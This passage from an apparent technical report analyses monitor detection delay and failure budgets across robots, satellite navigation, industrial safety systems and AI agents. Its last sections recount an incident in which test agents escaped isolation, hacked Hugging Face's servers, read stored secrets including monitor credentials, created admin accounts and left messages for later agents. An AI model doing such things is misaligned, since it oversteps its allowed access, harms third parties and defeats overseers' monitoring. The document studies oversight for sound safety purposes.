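Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also looked for the last checkpoint from which a run still had at least an even chance of success, which they call the recoverability horizon. In 52 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures, no checkpoint met this standard if the robot carried on. In the other 14, the last one came at about step 44. When the robot carried on, every real monitor raised its alarm after the recoverability horizon in more than half of the episodes that had both an alarm and a horizon. This is weaker evidence against the monitors than it seems, because the chance to recover often disappears early, and alarms at random times also came too late in about 73% of recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures.

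Improving the response to an alarm helped more than improving the alarm itself. The scripted recovery raised the number of failures with a recoverable checkpoint from 14 to 34. Responding to the same alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a reset reduced the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13. Even then, no monitor had a clearly lower cost than never intervening for the two main policies. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test runs.

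The results depend heavily on how often runs fail. One monitor did save time with a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs. The results also depend on how much harm a failure does. In these simulations, a failure wastes time, whereas in the warehouse nearly 90% of model failures would injure someone without a monitor. The robot's monitor prevents about 0.0087 injuries per mission, and even a false alarm in every mission would cause only 0.001 injuries per mission. The limit of 2% to 3% therefore doesn't apply to the warehouse, though the method of measuring the harm from both kinds of error in one unit still works there.

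### When to hand control back

How much an alarm disrupts work also depends on how long the fallback keeps control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two designs. An unlatched fallback releases control as soon as the condition that triggered it disappears, while a latched one keeps control until a separate condition is met. An unlatched fallback would be dangerous for the warehouse robot. A stationary robot makes no unusual prediction errors, so the symptom would disappear and the robot would drive off again on the same oil. A latched fallback would keep the robot stopped until someone inspected the floor, so each false alarm would stop it for longer and take up a person's time.

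Some designs set a stricter condition for handing control back than for taking it away. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) switches to the safe controller at one level of risk and back to the everyday controller at a much lower one, which prevents the machine from switching back and forth. It also requires the machine to reach the lower level within a fixed time, which must be long enough for the vehicle to slow down. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) constructs safety mechanisms that are guaranteed to stop interfering within a set time after a fault. The guarantee covers only a single, temporary fault of a kind the designers modelled, so it wouldn't cover an oil patch that stays on the floor.

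A latched fallback can also stop a controller that was about to recover. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes a simulated spacecraft whose learned controller identifies faulty actuators and adapts to them. Within the range of faults it had trained on, the controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4% of those that changed its strength. Latching the spacecraft into a safe hold could interrupt these recoveries, so Shojaei added a recovery-deadline certificate, which gives the controller time to recover before the fallback takes over. This kept the controller "94.5% autonomous" while still catching cases in which it did not recover.

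The certificate uses conformal prediction to set the deadline from recorded recovery times. With 99 recorded recoveries, a deadline at the 95th shortest time would interrupt at most 5% of future recoveries from the same conditions. This limits how often the fallback interrupts a recovery, but not the harm during the wait. If the deadline were 40 steps and the robot stayed just as dangerous throughout, waiting would add up to 0.01 × 0.001 × 40 = 0.0004 to the probability of harm, nearly doubling the total.

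Waiting makes more sense for a spacecraft far from any obstacle than for a robot among people. Even after retraining, Shojaei's controller also recovered from only 57–67% of faults outside its original training range. Recovery times for familiar faults would be a poor guide to recovery from these unfamiliar ones.

A system can also avoid switching too early by using a model to calculate the last safe moment. The method in *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) leaves the everyday controller in charge until shortly before recovery can no longer be guaranteed, and needs an accurate model only of the recovery behaviour. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses current conditions to calculate how far the machine can safely go before switching. Its everyday controller needed an average of only one brief intervention per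 run. Both methods would reduce needless stops on a dry floor but, like a Simplex switch, would not protect against oil.

### Reducing delay and false alarms together

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of harm only by increasing another. The engineers can reduce both by changing the quantities in the formula. The table shows the best threshold after each change when only harm is counted.

| Change | b | False alarms per mission, at most | Total harm |
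|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 2% | 0.00044 |
| Fallback takes effect in 1 step instead of 5 | 13.1 | 2% | 0.00040 |
| Fallback is ten times safer | 10.8 | 20% | 0.00039 |
| A second, equally informative sensor | 13.8 | 1% | 0.00031 |
| Half the speed, twice the steps | 14.5 | 1% | 0.00029 |
| A proof that covers half of the failures | 13.8 | 1% | 0.00028 |
| A sensor on which the failure is a shift of 2 | 14.5 | 0.5% | 0.00024 |

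Better observations help most because they reduce both detection delay and false alarms. Adding a second sensor provides less information if its noise isn't independent of the first's. Halme and Koivunen explain that when a machine can't read all its sensors at every step, it can recover some of the lost detection speed by using the evidence so far to choose which ones to read.

A faster fallback doesn't change the best threshold, because the reaction time d adds the same harm whatever b is. A safer fallback makes false alarms less harmful, so the threshold given by the formula allows ten times as many. That would mean a needless stop in one mission out of five, and the people running the warehouse would probably object.

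The figure for half speed assumes that each step becomes half as dangerous and that the robot still drives the same distance. Slower driving may also make the wheels slip less, which would weaken the evidence. The engineers would probably have to widen the lane for the proof to cover half of the failures.

A graded response can combine several of these improvements. Suppose that when the evidence reaches 8, the robot taps its brakes instead of stopping, and that a tap on oil produces an error three standard deviations larger than on a dry floor. Each tap on oil then adds 4.5 units of evidence on average, as much as nine steps without a tap. The evidence reaches 8 after about 16 steps and the stopping threshold of 13.1 about two taps later. This cuts the delay from 26 steps to about 18 and the total harm to 0.00036. On a dry floor, a tap usually lowers the evidence, and the robot drives on.

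The limit on false alarms doesn't change, because the monitor may use past evidence to choose its next measurement, just as it may to choose its stakes. Ordinary noise would trigger a tap about once every two missions. A tap takes a fraction of a second, while a full stop requires someone to walk over and inspect the floor.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. Its safeguard replaces risky actions with safe ones instead of blocking them. In simulated driving and online shopping, it prevented catastrophic outcomes while the agents kept performing their tasks.

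## Failure budgets in satellite navigation and industrial safety systems

Aircraft that navigate by satellite and factories with automatic shutdown systems already must meet numerical limits on undetected failures. Their engineers divide the permitted risk much as it is divided in the warehouse robot's bound, but they have better evidence for the numbers.

### What aviation requires of a satellite position

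An aircraft's receiver calculates its position from the travel times of satellite signals. If a satellite's clock drifts, the position can be badly wrong while the display looks normal. Aviation authorities therefore set an alert limit for each stage of flight, which is the largest acceptable position error. Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and the pilot gets no alert within a fixed time, called the time to alert.

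| Stage of flight | Alert limit | Time to alert | Integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an ocean | 7.4 km | 5 minutes | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | 10 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m horizontal, 10 to 35 m vertical | 6 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |

These limits come from the International Civil Aviation Organization's navigation standard, *Annex 10* (2018). The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Part 10A Aeronautical Telecommunications Radio Navigational Aids* (2024) repeats them. In a Category I approach, instruments guide the aircraft down to about 60 metres above the runway, so little time remains to correct an error. An alert after seven seconds is a miss under this definition, so integrity risk combines the harm from missed failures and the harm from late detection in one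 number, as the flight-test monitor's miss rate does.

Continuity risk is the probability that the aircraft unexpectedly loses the service during an operation. It includes false alerts, because the pilot has to give up the guidance even though nothing is wrong. For a Category I approach, the limit is 8 in a million for every 15 seconds. This is 40 times the integrity risk allowed for the whole approach, because an interrupted approach is far less dangerous than a misleading position. ICAO also requires availability of 99% to 99.999%, so a system that refused most approaches would not qualify.

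Like the robot's proof, these requirements are conditional. ICAO applies them only up to a defined level of radio interference, so the budget does not cover stronger jamming.

### Adding up the faults

The operator of GPS monitors it from the ground, but commits only to warning users of major faults within an hour on average and six hours at worst. An aircraft that needs an alert within six seconds must get it from another source. One planned solution is Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (ARAIM), in which the aircraft's receiver checks the satellites against each other. Its standards are still being developed, but the method is a clear example of how such a budget works.

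WG-C ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup Reference Airborne Algorithm Description Document* (2019) divides everything that could happen into fault hypotheses, such as "satellite 3 is faulty and the others are sound". The total integrity risk is then at most

m₀ + p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + P(faults not monitored)

Here pₖ is the prior probability of fault k, and mₖ is the probability that this fault causes an error above the alert limit without an alert. The term m₀ covers ordinary noise when there is no fault, so it corresponds to the robot's proof term.

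To find mₖ, the receiver calculates a second position without the suspected satellite. It raises an alert if the two positions differ by more than a threshold, for example 14 metres vertically. If that satellite is faulty, the second position contains only ordinary errors. If there is no alert, the two positions are within 14 metres of each other, so the main position can be wrong by 35 metres only if the second is wrong by at least 21 metres. Suppose constant errors contribute up to 1 metre and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 6 metres. The noise then has to exceed 3.3 standard deviations in one direction, which has a probability of 0.00043.

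This limit applies to faults of any size. A small fault does little damage, a large one triggers the alert, and the calculation covers the worst case in between. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* explains that searching for the worst case, or bounding the position error, avoids any assumption about the distribution of faults. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, by contrast, had to assume that future faults would resemble recorded ones.

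Suppose ten GPS satellites are in view, and the calculation above applies to each. The table uses the prior probabilities that GPS currently supports. The subgroup's budget is 100 misleading positions per billion approaches, half of ICAO's limit.

| Hypothesis | Cases per billion approaches | Probability of a miss | Misleading positions per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Nearly a billion | Negligible | 0 |
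| One faulty satellite | 100,000 | 0.00043 | 43 |
| Two faulty satellites | 4.5 | 1, not monitored | 4.5 |
| Fault across all of GPS | 10 | 1, not monitored | 10 |
| Total | | | 58 |

The receiver doesn't check for the last two kinds of fault, so every one counts as a miss in the budget. Each additional satellite doubles the number of possible fault combinations, so the receiver starts with single faults and stops once the remaining combinations are rare enough. The subgroup allows those remaining combinations to cause up to 80 of the 100 misleading positions. This allotment covers only known faults with known probabilities.

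For faults outside the list, the subgroup suggests also testing whether all the measurements agree as closely as ordinary noise would allow. If this test fails while every comparison of positions passes, the fault is probably unlisted, and the receiver must treat its error bound as invalid. The test adds almost no burden on the receiver, but it adds no guaranteed protection against listed faults, and nobody can calculate how often it would miss unlisted ones.

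The protection level is the position error at which the calculated risk equals the budget. In this example, it is about 34 metres vertically, which is below the alert limit of 35 metres, so the pilot may use the approach. If a satellite dropped below the horizon and the noise in the second positions grew to 7 metres, the protection level would rise to at least 37 metres, and the approach would be unavailable even though no satellite was faulty. The receiver therefore checks continually whether its monitor is good enough for the current operation. A warehouse robot could similarly enter a busy crossing only when its sensors could detect a failure in time.

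A receiver can also respond to an alert by excluding the faulty satellite and continuing to navigate. *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (2021) notes that this reduces continuity risk but increases integrity risk, because the receiver may exclude the wrong satellite.

Another approach is to give less weight to any measurement that looks inconsistent. This often makes position estimates more accurate, but *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors* (2025) warns that the probabilities of missed detections and false alarms can be hard to bound without a clear statistical test. The approach can therefore be hard to include in a failure budget even when it performs well on average.

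### Where the fault probabilities come from

The prior probabilities start from commitments made by the organisations that run the satellites. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring Performance Analysis Report* (2025) compares these commitments with the satellites' record. The GPS commitment is at most one fault per 100,000 satellite-hours. Multiplying this by an average fault duration of one hour gives a probability of 1 in 100,000 that a given satellite is faulty at any moment. The prior therefore depends on how quickly the ground staff respond, and a slower response would use up more of the aircraft's budget.

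Between January 2008 and June 2023, the FAA counted seven GPS faults. With 30 satellites, that is about one per 580,000 satellite-hours, nearly six times better than the commitment. Even in the worst four years, which had five faults, the fault rate was about half the committed rate. Most of the faults were clock errors, but in June 2012 an update introduced an orbit error of 1,700 metres, and the satellite broadcast a healthy status throughout the 26-minute fault.

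The FAA gives the average duration as 29 minutes, but that figure matches only the first six faults in its list. The seventh and latest fault lasted three hours, which raises the average to about 51 minutes, still below the promised hour.

The record provides much less evidence about faults that affect all of GPS at once. None of the seven faults affected more than one satellite, but by the rule of three, fifteen and a half years without a GPS-wide fault show with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 22,000 in a billion, if a fault lasts an hour. The budget assumes 10 in a billion, so that figure rests on the operator's commitment and engineering judgement. The commitment for Galileo, the European system, is only 200,000 in a billion, so a receiver that uses Galileo has to monitor for system-wide faults, for example by comparing its position with one based on GPS alone.

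The FAA also checks the model of ordinary noise. In the second quarter of 2023, the spread of each GPS satellite's errors was less than half the value the satellite broadcast to receivers. For a robot, this corresponds to checking a deliberately pessimistic world model against its prediction errors every few months.

### Failures that only a test reveals

A factory's shutdown system may sit idle for years until a tank overheats or pressure rises too high. If a valve has seized in the meantime, nobody may notice until the system has to act. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, therefore divides dangerous failures into detected and undetected ones. Detected failures are those that automatic self-tests, called diagnostics, find soon after they happen, and the proportion of dangerous failures found this way is the diagnostic coverage. Undetected failures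 remain until the next proof test, a periodic inspection that checks whether the whole system still works.

The main measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is also the average fraction of time that the system would be unable to respond. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) presents the standard's formula for a system with a single channel. Multiplied out, and with the same repair time for every failure, it becomes

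PFD = λ_DU × (T₁/2 + repair time) + λ_DD × repair time

where λ_DU and λ_DD are the rates of undetected and detected dangerous failures, and T₁ is the time between proof tests. The formula uses half of T₁ because a failure is equally likely to happen at any time between two tests, so on average it remains hidden for half the interval.

Suppose dangerous failures happen at a rate of 0.000001 per hour, diagnostics detect 90% of them, repairs take 8 hours, and the engineers test the system once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Then

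- undetected failures contribute 0.0000001 × (4,380 + 8) ≈ 0.00044
- detected failures contribute 0.0000009 × 8 ≈ 0.000007

Nine out of ten failures are detected, but they account for less than 2% of the total downtime because each lasts 8 hours instead of about six months. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that known downtime counts only if the equipment keeps running during the repair, so even this small share disappears if the factory stops for repairs.

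The proof test limits the damage from missed failures only if it is thorough. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives a formula in which failures that the proof test can't find remain for the system's whole life. The table shows the effect of this and other changes, assuming a 20-year life.

| Design | Undetected failures | Detected failures | Total PFD |
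|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.00044 | 0.000007 | 0.00045 |
| No diagnostics | 0.0044 | 0 | 0.0044 |
| 99% diagnostic coverage | 0.00004 | 0.000008 | 0.00005 |
| Proof test every three months | 0.00011 | 0.000007 | 0.00012 |
| Yearly proof test that finds 90% of hidden failures | 0.0013 | 0.000007 | 0.0013 |
| No proof tests | 0.0088 | 0.000007 | 0.0088 |

In the fifth row, only one dangerous failure in a hundred escapes both the diagnostics and the proof test, yet these failures account for about two thirds of the PFD. Rare failures that a monitor misses and nobody ever finds can therefore matter more than common misses that are found later.

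A partial test can still substantially lower a safety device's probability of failure on demand (PFD). HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, gives the example of a valve that engineers can test fully only when the plant shuts down, every four years. With the full test alone, the valve's PFD is 0.032. Moving the valve part of the way every three months reveals just over half of its dangerous failures, which lowers the PFD to 0.015. Nearly all of the remaining PFD comes from failures that only the full test can find.

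The warehouse robot's bound implicitly relies on something like a proof test, because it assumes the world model holds at the start of every mission. If the monitor missed a worn tyre and nobody inspected the robot afterwards, the next mission would start with the model already broken. At the running example's rate of harm, the robot would then almost certainly injure someone during that mission unless the monitor caught the failure. The engineers therefore need to inspect the tyres and floor between missions, or include failures left over from earlier missions in p.

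### Needless shutdowns and second channels

Like the robot's bound, the PFD does not include lost production. Engineers calculate a separate spurious-trip rate, which is how often the system shuts the plant down when nothing is wrong with the plant. These trips come from "safe failures", which make the system act when it shouldn't. At a rate of 0.000002 safe failures per hour, a single channel causes a needless shutdown about once in 57 years. If the plant also stops whenever diagnostics find a dangerous failure, it stops about once in 39 years.

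If engineers add a second channel and let either one shut the plant down, the system fails to act only when both have failed, but spurious trips become about twice as frequent. If they require both channels to agree, spurious trips become rare, but the PFD doubles to about 0.0009, because one failed channel is enough to prevent a shutdown.

Letting either channel act lowers the PFD less than simple multiplication suggests. If the channels failed independently, the PFD would be about 0.0000003. But Analog Devices' *Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture* describes typical cases in which 1% to 10% of failures disable both channels at once. If 10% of undetected failures and 5% of detected ones do so, the standard's formula gives a PFD of about 0.000045. This is a tenth of the PFD for one channel, but more than 150 times the figure for independent channels. Shared failures account for nearly all of this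 PFD, as in Littlewood and Rushby's analysis of nuclear protection systems.

### A deadline for detection and reaction

Car makers limit the detection delay instead of averaging over it. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) quotes ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, which defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Texas Instruments explains in a manual for one of its microcontrollers that detection and reaction must both fit within this interval.

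In the earlier example, the robot reaches oil 50 steps before a crossing. If it takes 50 steps a second, the interval is one second, and braking leaves 0.9 seconds for detection. A self-test that runs every hundredth of a second can always meet this deadline if it always recognises the fault. A statistical monitor meets it only with some probability, and the robot's monitor could be late in up to 8% of failures that shift the errors by one standard deviation. If someone is already standing next to the robot when it reaches the oil, the interval is close to zero and no monitor can help.

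The interval can also be hard to determine. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but they currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) adds that ISO 26262 requires engineers to divide the interval appropriately but gives very little guidance on how. *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) replaces some of the subjective judgement with basic equations of motion for commercial trucks.

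### What a new world model lacks

These budgets rely on a list of possible faults, records of how often they occur, and physics that stays the same from year to year. A newly built world model has an incomplete list of faults, no service record, and only some of the stable physics.

The most obvious problem is that the robot lacks a failure record. The FAA could draw on about four million satellite-hours, and factories can use failure rates from many similar valves and sensors. ISO's *Safety of machinery* includes constant failure rates among the basic assumptions of its calculations. There is no reason to expect the robot's p to be constant, and much of any record it builds up stops applying if the company moves the robot to another building or retrains its model.

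Component records can't fill this gap. The chip maker Infineon explains that random faults occur only in hardware. A mistake in a world model is a design fault, and every robot that uses the model has it. How often the mistake matters depends on how often the robots meet the conditions that expose it. The engineers could know a wheel sensor's failure rate from its records without knowing how often the floor will be slippery.

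A deeper problem is listing the faults that the monitor must cover. Satellites can fail for many reasons, but the receiver only needs to consider one effect, a wrong distance to the satellite. The fault "satellite 3's distance is wrong by any amount" covers both a broken clock and a bad orbit update. The other satellites provide a separate estimate of the position, so the monitor can check the position error in metres, which determines the danger. The robot has only one floor under it, so it has no similar separate estimate, and a dangerous failure such as a bald tyre may hardly change its prediction errors. The engineers therefore can't calculate a worst case that covers every failure.

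The robot shares some of the stable physics. On a dry floor, its speed and braking distance determine how much warning it needs, as they do for a truck. On oil, a deadline calculated this way would be too late, as would the braking triggered by a Simplex switch. The movements of people and forklifts follow no fixed law and can change whenever the warehouse changes its shifts.

Satellite navigation has the same difficulty when the satellites are new. *Impact of Cascading Faults on Mega-Constellation Augmented GNSS PPP Integrity* (2020) studies navigation that uses additional signals from large commercial constellations. Its predecessor derived new models of the measurement errors, which "still need to be validated". Until someone validates such models, any integrity risk calculated from them is conditional, like the robot's proof.

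The warehouse's engineers can still adopt several of these practices. They can schedule inspections as proof tests, set a deadline for each known hazard, and reserve part of the budget for failures they have chosen not to monitor. They can also start with a deliberately high p and lower it as the robots complete more missions, much as the GPS commitment is well above the observed fault rate. But the GPS operator commits to dealing with faults within an hour on average, and the warehouse would have to make a similar commitment about its floors before the engineers could include it in the budget.

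## Applying the bound to AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks on its own by writing code, searching for information and using other software. Its world model would have to describe people, companies and computer networks, which are much harder to model than wheels on a floor.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that safety-critical AI systems need numerical safety guarantees, as aircraft and nuclear plants do. In its framework, a world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Like the robot's proof, this guarantee is conditional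 on the model, and the verifier's limit is part of ε.

The world model can list a set of actions each person might take, rather than predict exactly what they will do. The verifier must then check the specification for all of these actions, much as the robot's certificate covered every shift up to a limit.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying AI systems could carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate enough models are possible. This is only partly convincing, because an AI system might plan well with a model that no human can read or audit. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

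They give a simple bound for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, a system with a proof of safety stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. The warehouse robot's model has about a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, so the bound is 99% for a 10,000-step mission. For an agent that takes a million steps at the same q, it is only 37%. Like the crude bound for the underwater vehicle, this one assumes that every model failure causes harm and leaves out any protection from a monitor.

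Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking the world model during operation, because its assumptions may hold only part of the time. If the observations suggest that the model is inaccurate, a trustworthy backup should bring the system to a safe state. In their example of a self-driving car, the backup has its own world model with weaker assumptions, so it can still be safe after the main model has failed. This still leaves the risk from missed model failures and detection delay, which they overlook when they suggest that disabling the system in this way would leave no unaccounted risk.

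They also suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. This shortens the horizon, but if the engineers repeat the verification with the same world model, they won't discover that the world has changed. They would also have to check the assumptions, as a factory does in a proof test.

### A guarantee that covers many world models

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider what to do when nobody knows which world model is right. They start with a list of possible models, called theories, and give each a prior probability. A program called a guardrail updates these probabilities as observations arrive. Before the agent acts, the guardrail calculates the probability that the action will cause harm under each plausible theory. It blocks the action if any of these harm probabilities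 is above a limit C.

Suppose the warehouse robot is about to cross a walkway at full speed, and C is 0.001.

| Theory | Current probability | Probability of harm at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 0.99 | 0.000001 |
| Worn tyre | 0.0092 | 0.0001 |
| Oil | 0.0008 | 0.02 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by each theory's probability, is about 0.00002, so a guardrail that used the average would let the robot move at full speed. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail instead blocks full speed as long as the theory that there is oil counts as plausible.

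The guardrail ranks theories by probability and treats a theory as plausible if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always plausible. In that case, the guardrail never underestimates the probability of harm. If the floor is oily, the prior for oil was 0.01 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.0005. Oil has a current probability of 0.0008, so it is still plausible.

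The proof uses the fact that 1 divided by the true theory's current probability doesn't rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

C limits the harm from one action, so the limits have to be added up over a mission of T steps:

P(harm) ≤ δ + C × T + P(the true theory is not on the list)

The first two terms are part of the proof error. To keep C × T below 0.0001 over 10,000 steps, the robot would need C below 0.00000001. The last term replaces the probability of model failure. Oil no longer counts as a model failure because the list includes it, but a kind of failure that nobody thought of still does.

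There is no delay term, because the guardrail doesn't wait for evidence of oil before it acts, but this means the robot must always be cautious. If oil could appear at any of 10,000 steps, the list needs a separate theory for each step, and a total prior of 0.01 leaves 0.000001 for each. The theorem then requires α to be below 0.00000005. No observation can count against the theory that oil will appear at the next step, so that theory always stays plausible. The robot would have to approach every crossing as slowly as if there were oil on it.

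Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a certain size caused an explosion and ended the game. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it seldom intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. The game had 1,024 equally likely theories, so for δ = 5% the theorem's guarantee applies only when α is below about 0.00005, near the cautious end of the range.

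Other open problems include calculating the probabilities for realistic theories and correcting for errors when a neural network estimates them. Later work on monitors provides some of what is missing from both papers. Giacobbe and colleagues' monitor has a limit on detection delay, and Wan and colleagues' checker covers every controller, including one that searches for the checker's errors.

### The Hugging Face incident

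An incident in July 2026 provides real figures for detection delay and reaction time, although it involved no formal proof. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The tests relied on the assumption that the agents were isolated from the internet. That assumption failed, and the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for material to help with their tasks.

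Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Event | Date and time (UTC) | Time since isolation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet | 8 July, 00:06 | |
| First confirmed leak from Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July, 04:38 | 3.2 days |
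| Hugging Face cuts off access | 13 July | 5 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 8 days |
| OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert | 19 July, 12:03 | 11.5 days |
| OpenAI starts to stop the tests | 19 July, 17:37 | 11.7 days |
| OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | 20 July | 12 days |
| OpenAI discloses its role | 21 July | 13 days |

The detection delay was 11.5 days and the reaction time was about 5.6 hours. OpenAI would have needed an alarm within about 71 hours of the isolation failure to prevent the first leak with the same reaction time. A somewhat faster response to the alert of 19 July would have made no difference to Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion six days earlier.

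Disclosure dates are a poor substitute for detection dates. They would give a delay of 8 or 13 days, depending on which company's announcement one used. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI didn't know its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. Disclosure does matter to other companies, which may not know they need to protect themselves until someone warns them.

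The delay is much longer if counted from 26 May, when the agents first reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity at around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a security test, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected server offline and added restrictions. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again within about a day.

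OpenAI began to stop the tests on 19 July, almost 54 days after the first escape. An alarm reduces harm only if it triggers the fallback, so the alert of 27 June, which did not, counts as no alarm in the bound. The response of 5 July resembles an unlatched fallback, because the tests restarted before the agents were securely isolated.

The incident also shows how a failure can carry over from one mission to the next. OpenAI replaced the server in early July, but it had done some of the training of the agents' underlying model during the earlier period of internet access. Agents in separate tests also left messages for one another, so one agent could use what another had learned. Treating each test as a fresh mission would therefore underestimate p, as it would for a robot that keeps its worn tyre between missions.

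Part of the problem was that, before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal deployments and training runs, which it considered the riskiest. In the satellite navigation budget, failures during the tests would have counted as unmonitored faults, with a miss probability of 1.

Independent checking of these dates has been limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the isolation failure and the attack but none of the alerts. OpenAI did hire the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

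We also can't estimate p from one incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models hacked real systems during testing too. This suggests that such failures aren't confined to one company, but estimating their rate would require the total number of tests and some idea of how many failures nobody noticed.

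### Harm within minutes

OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps take the full time, the agents run for an hour after the activity surfaces. On 19 July, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a one-hour response would have prevented this.

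An hour is too long for some kinds of harm. The table shows the probability of harm before someone stops the agent, assuming the agent has the same chance of causing harm in every minute after an isolation failure.

| Average time from failure to harm | Stopped after 11.7 days | Stopped after 1 hour | Stopped after 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 98% | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 1 hour | Nearly 100% | 63% | 1.7% |
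| 10 minutes | Nearly 100% | 99.8% | 9.5% |
| 1 minute | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 63% |

A one-hour response removes most of the delay term when harm takes about three days, as it did in July, but almost none of it when harm takes ten minutes, leaving the term close to p.

The time a monitor has to raise an alarm depends on which event it watches for. The last step before the first leak from Hugging Face took three minutes, but by then the agents had been on the internet for more than three days. A monitor that checked the isolation assumption had days to raise an alarm before the leak, while one that looked for stolen data had no time to do so.

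When harm follows a failure almost at once, the check has to come before the action. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an optional mode in which a second model reviews certain risky actions before they take effect. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each test run it examined from the incident. Such a review removes the detection delay for the actions it catches, but the probability of a missed failure remains substantial, especially if an agent keeps trying.

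### Harm that is permanent or outlasts the agent

The bound counts a mission as harmful if any harm happens. This suits injuries, but it misses much of what an alarm can achieve when damage builds up over time. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Stopping them after the first server would have reduced the damage considerably, but the bound would still have counted the mission as harmful. If the damage can be repaired, the expected amount of damage is probably a better measure than the probability that any occurs. If the first harmful act is irreversible, such as publishing a secret, a late alarm can only prevent further harm.

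Stopping an agent may also fail to stop the harm. Stolen credentials keep working until their owner changes them. On 19 July, agents built on a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

Harm that occurs after the agent has stopped counts as fallback harm in the bound. The warehouse robot's true alarms contributed only 0.00001 to this term. If an agent with the same p of 0.01 left something behind that caused harm after half of its true alarms, the term would be 0.005, or 50 times the robot's proof error. Faster detection might reduce this number by giving the agent less time to leave things behind, but someone would still have to clean up whatever it did leave.

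The engineers could instead count the fallback as effective only when the clean-up is complete, which makes the reaction time much longer. OpenAI began stopping the tests within six hours of the alert, but it took until 29 July, ten days after the alert, to shut down every version it had found of the models involved.

### Safety cases and their missing numbers

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. The method comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use it to explain why their most advanced systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The bound could form the numerical part of a safety case, with evidence for each term.

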